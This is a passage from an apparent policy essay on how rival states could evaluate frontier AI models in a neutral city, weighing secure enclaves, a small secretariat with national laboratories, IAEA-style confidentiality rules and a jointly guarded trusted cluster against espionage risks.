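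If the enclave is secure, a thief cannot get the weights from it, but he could still steal from the evaluator. In the trial, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers, so they had both the questions and any dangerous answers it gave. A centre in Vienna that worked this way would have to guard the same material, even if the sealed computer were in Ireland.

So far the method suits tests that send a fixed set of prompts. An enclave could also read activations or retrain a model if both parties approved the program, but the 2026 trial did not attempt this. Approval takes time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the 2024 rehearsal took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds of computing. At that pace, an evaluator would need 14 hours to try 30 ideas, almost all of it spent agreeing on what to run.

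Rivals would disagree about whose chips to use. The guarantee assumes that the cloud operator and the chipmaker won't collude. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes a similar method, also requires trust in the hardware vendor. The trial used Google's cloud and Intel and NVIDIA processors. All three companies are American, so a Chinese official who remembers Crypto AG might expect that Washington could make them cooperate. The Chinese company Huawei has also worked on confidential computing, but an American developer would have the same doubts about sending its weights to a Huawei chip.

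Confidential computing does not protect both sides equally, though. If an American model runs on American chips, its developer has little to fear, while a Chinese evaluator risks having its questions stolen and getting a false result. The evaluator can limit the first risk by writing questions for that test alone, but it has no comparable way to limit the second. Confidential computing is therefore most useful between parties that already trust the same chipmaker, such as an American company and a European institute.

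### An office in the neutral city and laboratories elsewhere

The CTBTO's preparatory commission has its office in Vienna, but most of its more than 330 monitoring facilities are elsewhere, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). An AI body could divide its work in a similar way. A small secretariat in Vienna or Geneva would agree on test methods and publish results, while national laboratories would test the models under their own governments' protection.

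The arrangement does not rule out any test, because each laboratory can have whatever access its government and the developer agree to. But the secretariat could not check results itself.

A thief in the host city could take the secretariat's correspondence, its methods and any reports the laboratories sent it. To avoid a leak like that of the Novichok report, the secretariat could give member states only its conclusions and leave the instructions for defeating a model's safeguards with the laboratory that discovered them.

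Other countries can measure the tremors from a nuclear explosion, so the state that sets it off does not control all the evidence. But a model running in California leaves no trace that a laboratory in China could measure, so if an American laboratory declared an American model safe, Beijing would have to take its word. Friendly governments worry about this too, though less. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, writes that governments around the world do not want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments.

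Joint practice could reduce the distrust. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly developed and tested ways to measure nuclear explosions, to check compliance with a 1974 treaty. AI laboratories in rival countries could download the same open model, run the same tests and compare their scores. If the scores matched, each side would know that the other could measure properly, but not whether it would report honestly on its own secret models.

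### How the atomic agency protects what inspectors learn

The IAEA faces the same foreign intelligence officers as any new AI centre in Vienna would, and it holds sensitive information about nuclear plants in many countries. It protects this information partly by limiting what it collects. Its standard safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, restricts it to the minimum information its task requires and obliges it to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

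If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings on that state's premises, so no copy has to go to Vienna. The state can also object to a particular inspector. With narrow exceptions, the agency may not pass what it learns to other governments. A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access and in return requires strict confidentiality rules, including conditions in staff contracts and procedures for handling breaches. When the agency sends samples to outside laboratories, it labels them with codes so the analysts do not know where they came from.

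These written rules do not show how often spies have got around them. The agency's confidential reports on Iran have often reached journalists soon after member states received them, but the rule about drawings limits what any leak in Vienna can reveal.

An AI centre could copy most of these rules. But the analogy fails if the centre asks for a model's weights, because a nuclear inspector does not need to take away a copy of what she inspects. Evaluators who studied the model at the developer's site and took home only their findings would come much closer to the IAEA's practice.

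A second difference is that an inspector's instruments work even if the plant's operator knows all about them, while an AI evaluator's questions often have to stay secret. The IAEA's rules mainly protect the inspected party, so an AI centre would need extra rules to protect the evaluators.

Even inspectors who take nothing away may meet resistance from industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. It recommends that AI inspectors visit only the largest data centres and that governments design the visits to protect such secrets.

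### A site that rivals guard together

Rival states could also bring a model to a neutral city without relying on the host to protect it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a *trusted cluster*, a group of computers where each side provides the security it cares about. Suppose China wants to test an American model in Geneva. Swiss police would guard the street outside, and the two sides would handle security inside. The Chinese side supplies, guards and runs the computers, so it can believe the result. The American side controls everything that leaves by supervising the operators, searching them at the exit and blocking radio signals from the room. It lets out only an agreed amount of information, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

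This would give China much better evidence than a report from California, and a weak host would matter less because neither side would rely on it inside the building. But the weights would be in that building, on computers China had built. A thief would have to get them past the American guards, perhaps by bribing one. Those guards would live in Geneva for months, so the Swiss service would still have to notice if someone approached them.

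The limit on outgoing information rules out much useful work. A Chinese evaluator who may report only "fail" cannot tell the American developer which dangerous answer the model gave. Evaluators also couldn't take a surprising result home to study with colleagues, so the site is better suited to a few agreed tests than to open-ended research.

The strongest objection to a heavily guarded site is that the guards may be spies. They hold the keys, watch the cameras and know which engineer is lonely or short of money. If Western services secured a centre in Vienna, China would see them as the people best placed to steal its models, and the United States would think the same of Chinese guards.

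Mixed patrols do not solve the problem because they would bring trained officers from both sides into the building. Splitting the work, as in the Geneva example, is better because neither state depends on its rival to protect its secret. But the American side would have to make sure the Chinese computers contained no hidden transmitter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that rivals scan each other's devices and take random samples apart, though it says this is harder for the powerful computers that analyse models than for simple sensors.

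I would expect most developers to refuse such a site for now, even if their governments wanted it.

A site secured by only one bloc has even less chance, because the other bloc would have to hand its model to the intelligence services it most wants to protect the model from.

The host's weakness matters less if the neutral city holds no models, because a guard who spied there could steal only test questions and reports. A centre in Vienna or Geneva could therefore start as an office, send small teams to developers and use sealed computers when its questions have to stay secret. The results might convince friendly governments but probably not the United States and China, which would have to decide whether stronger evidence about each other's models is worth the risk of a jointly guarded site.
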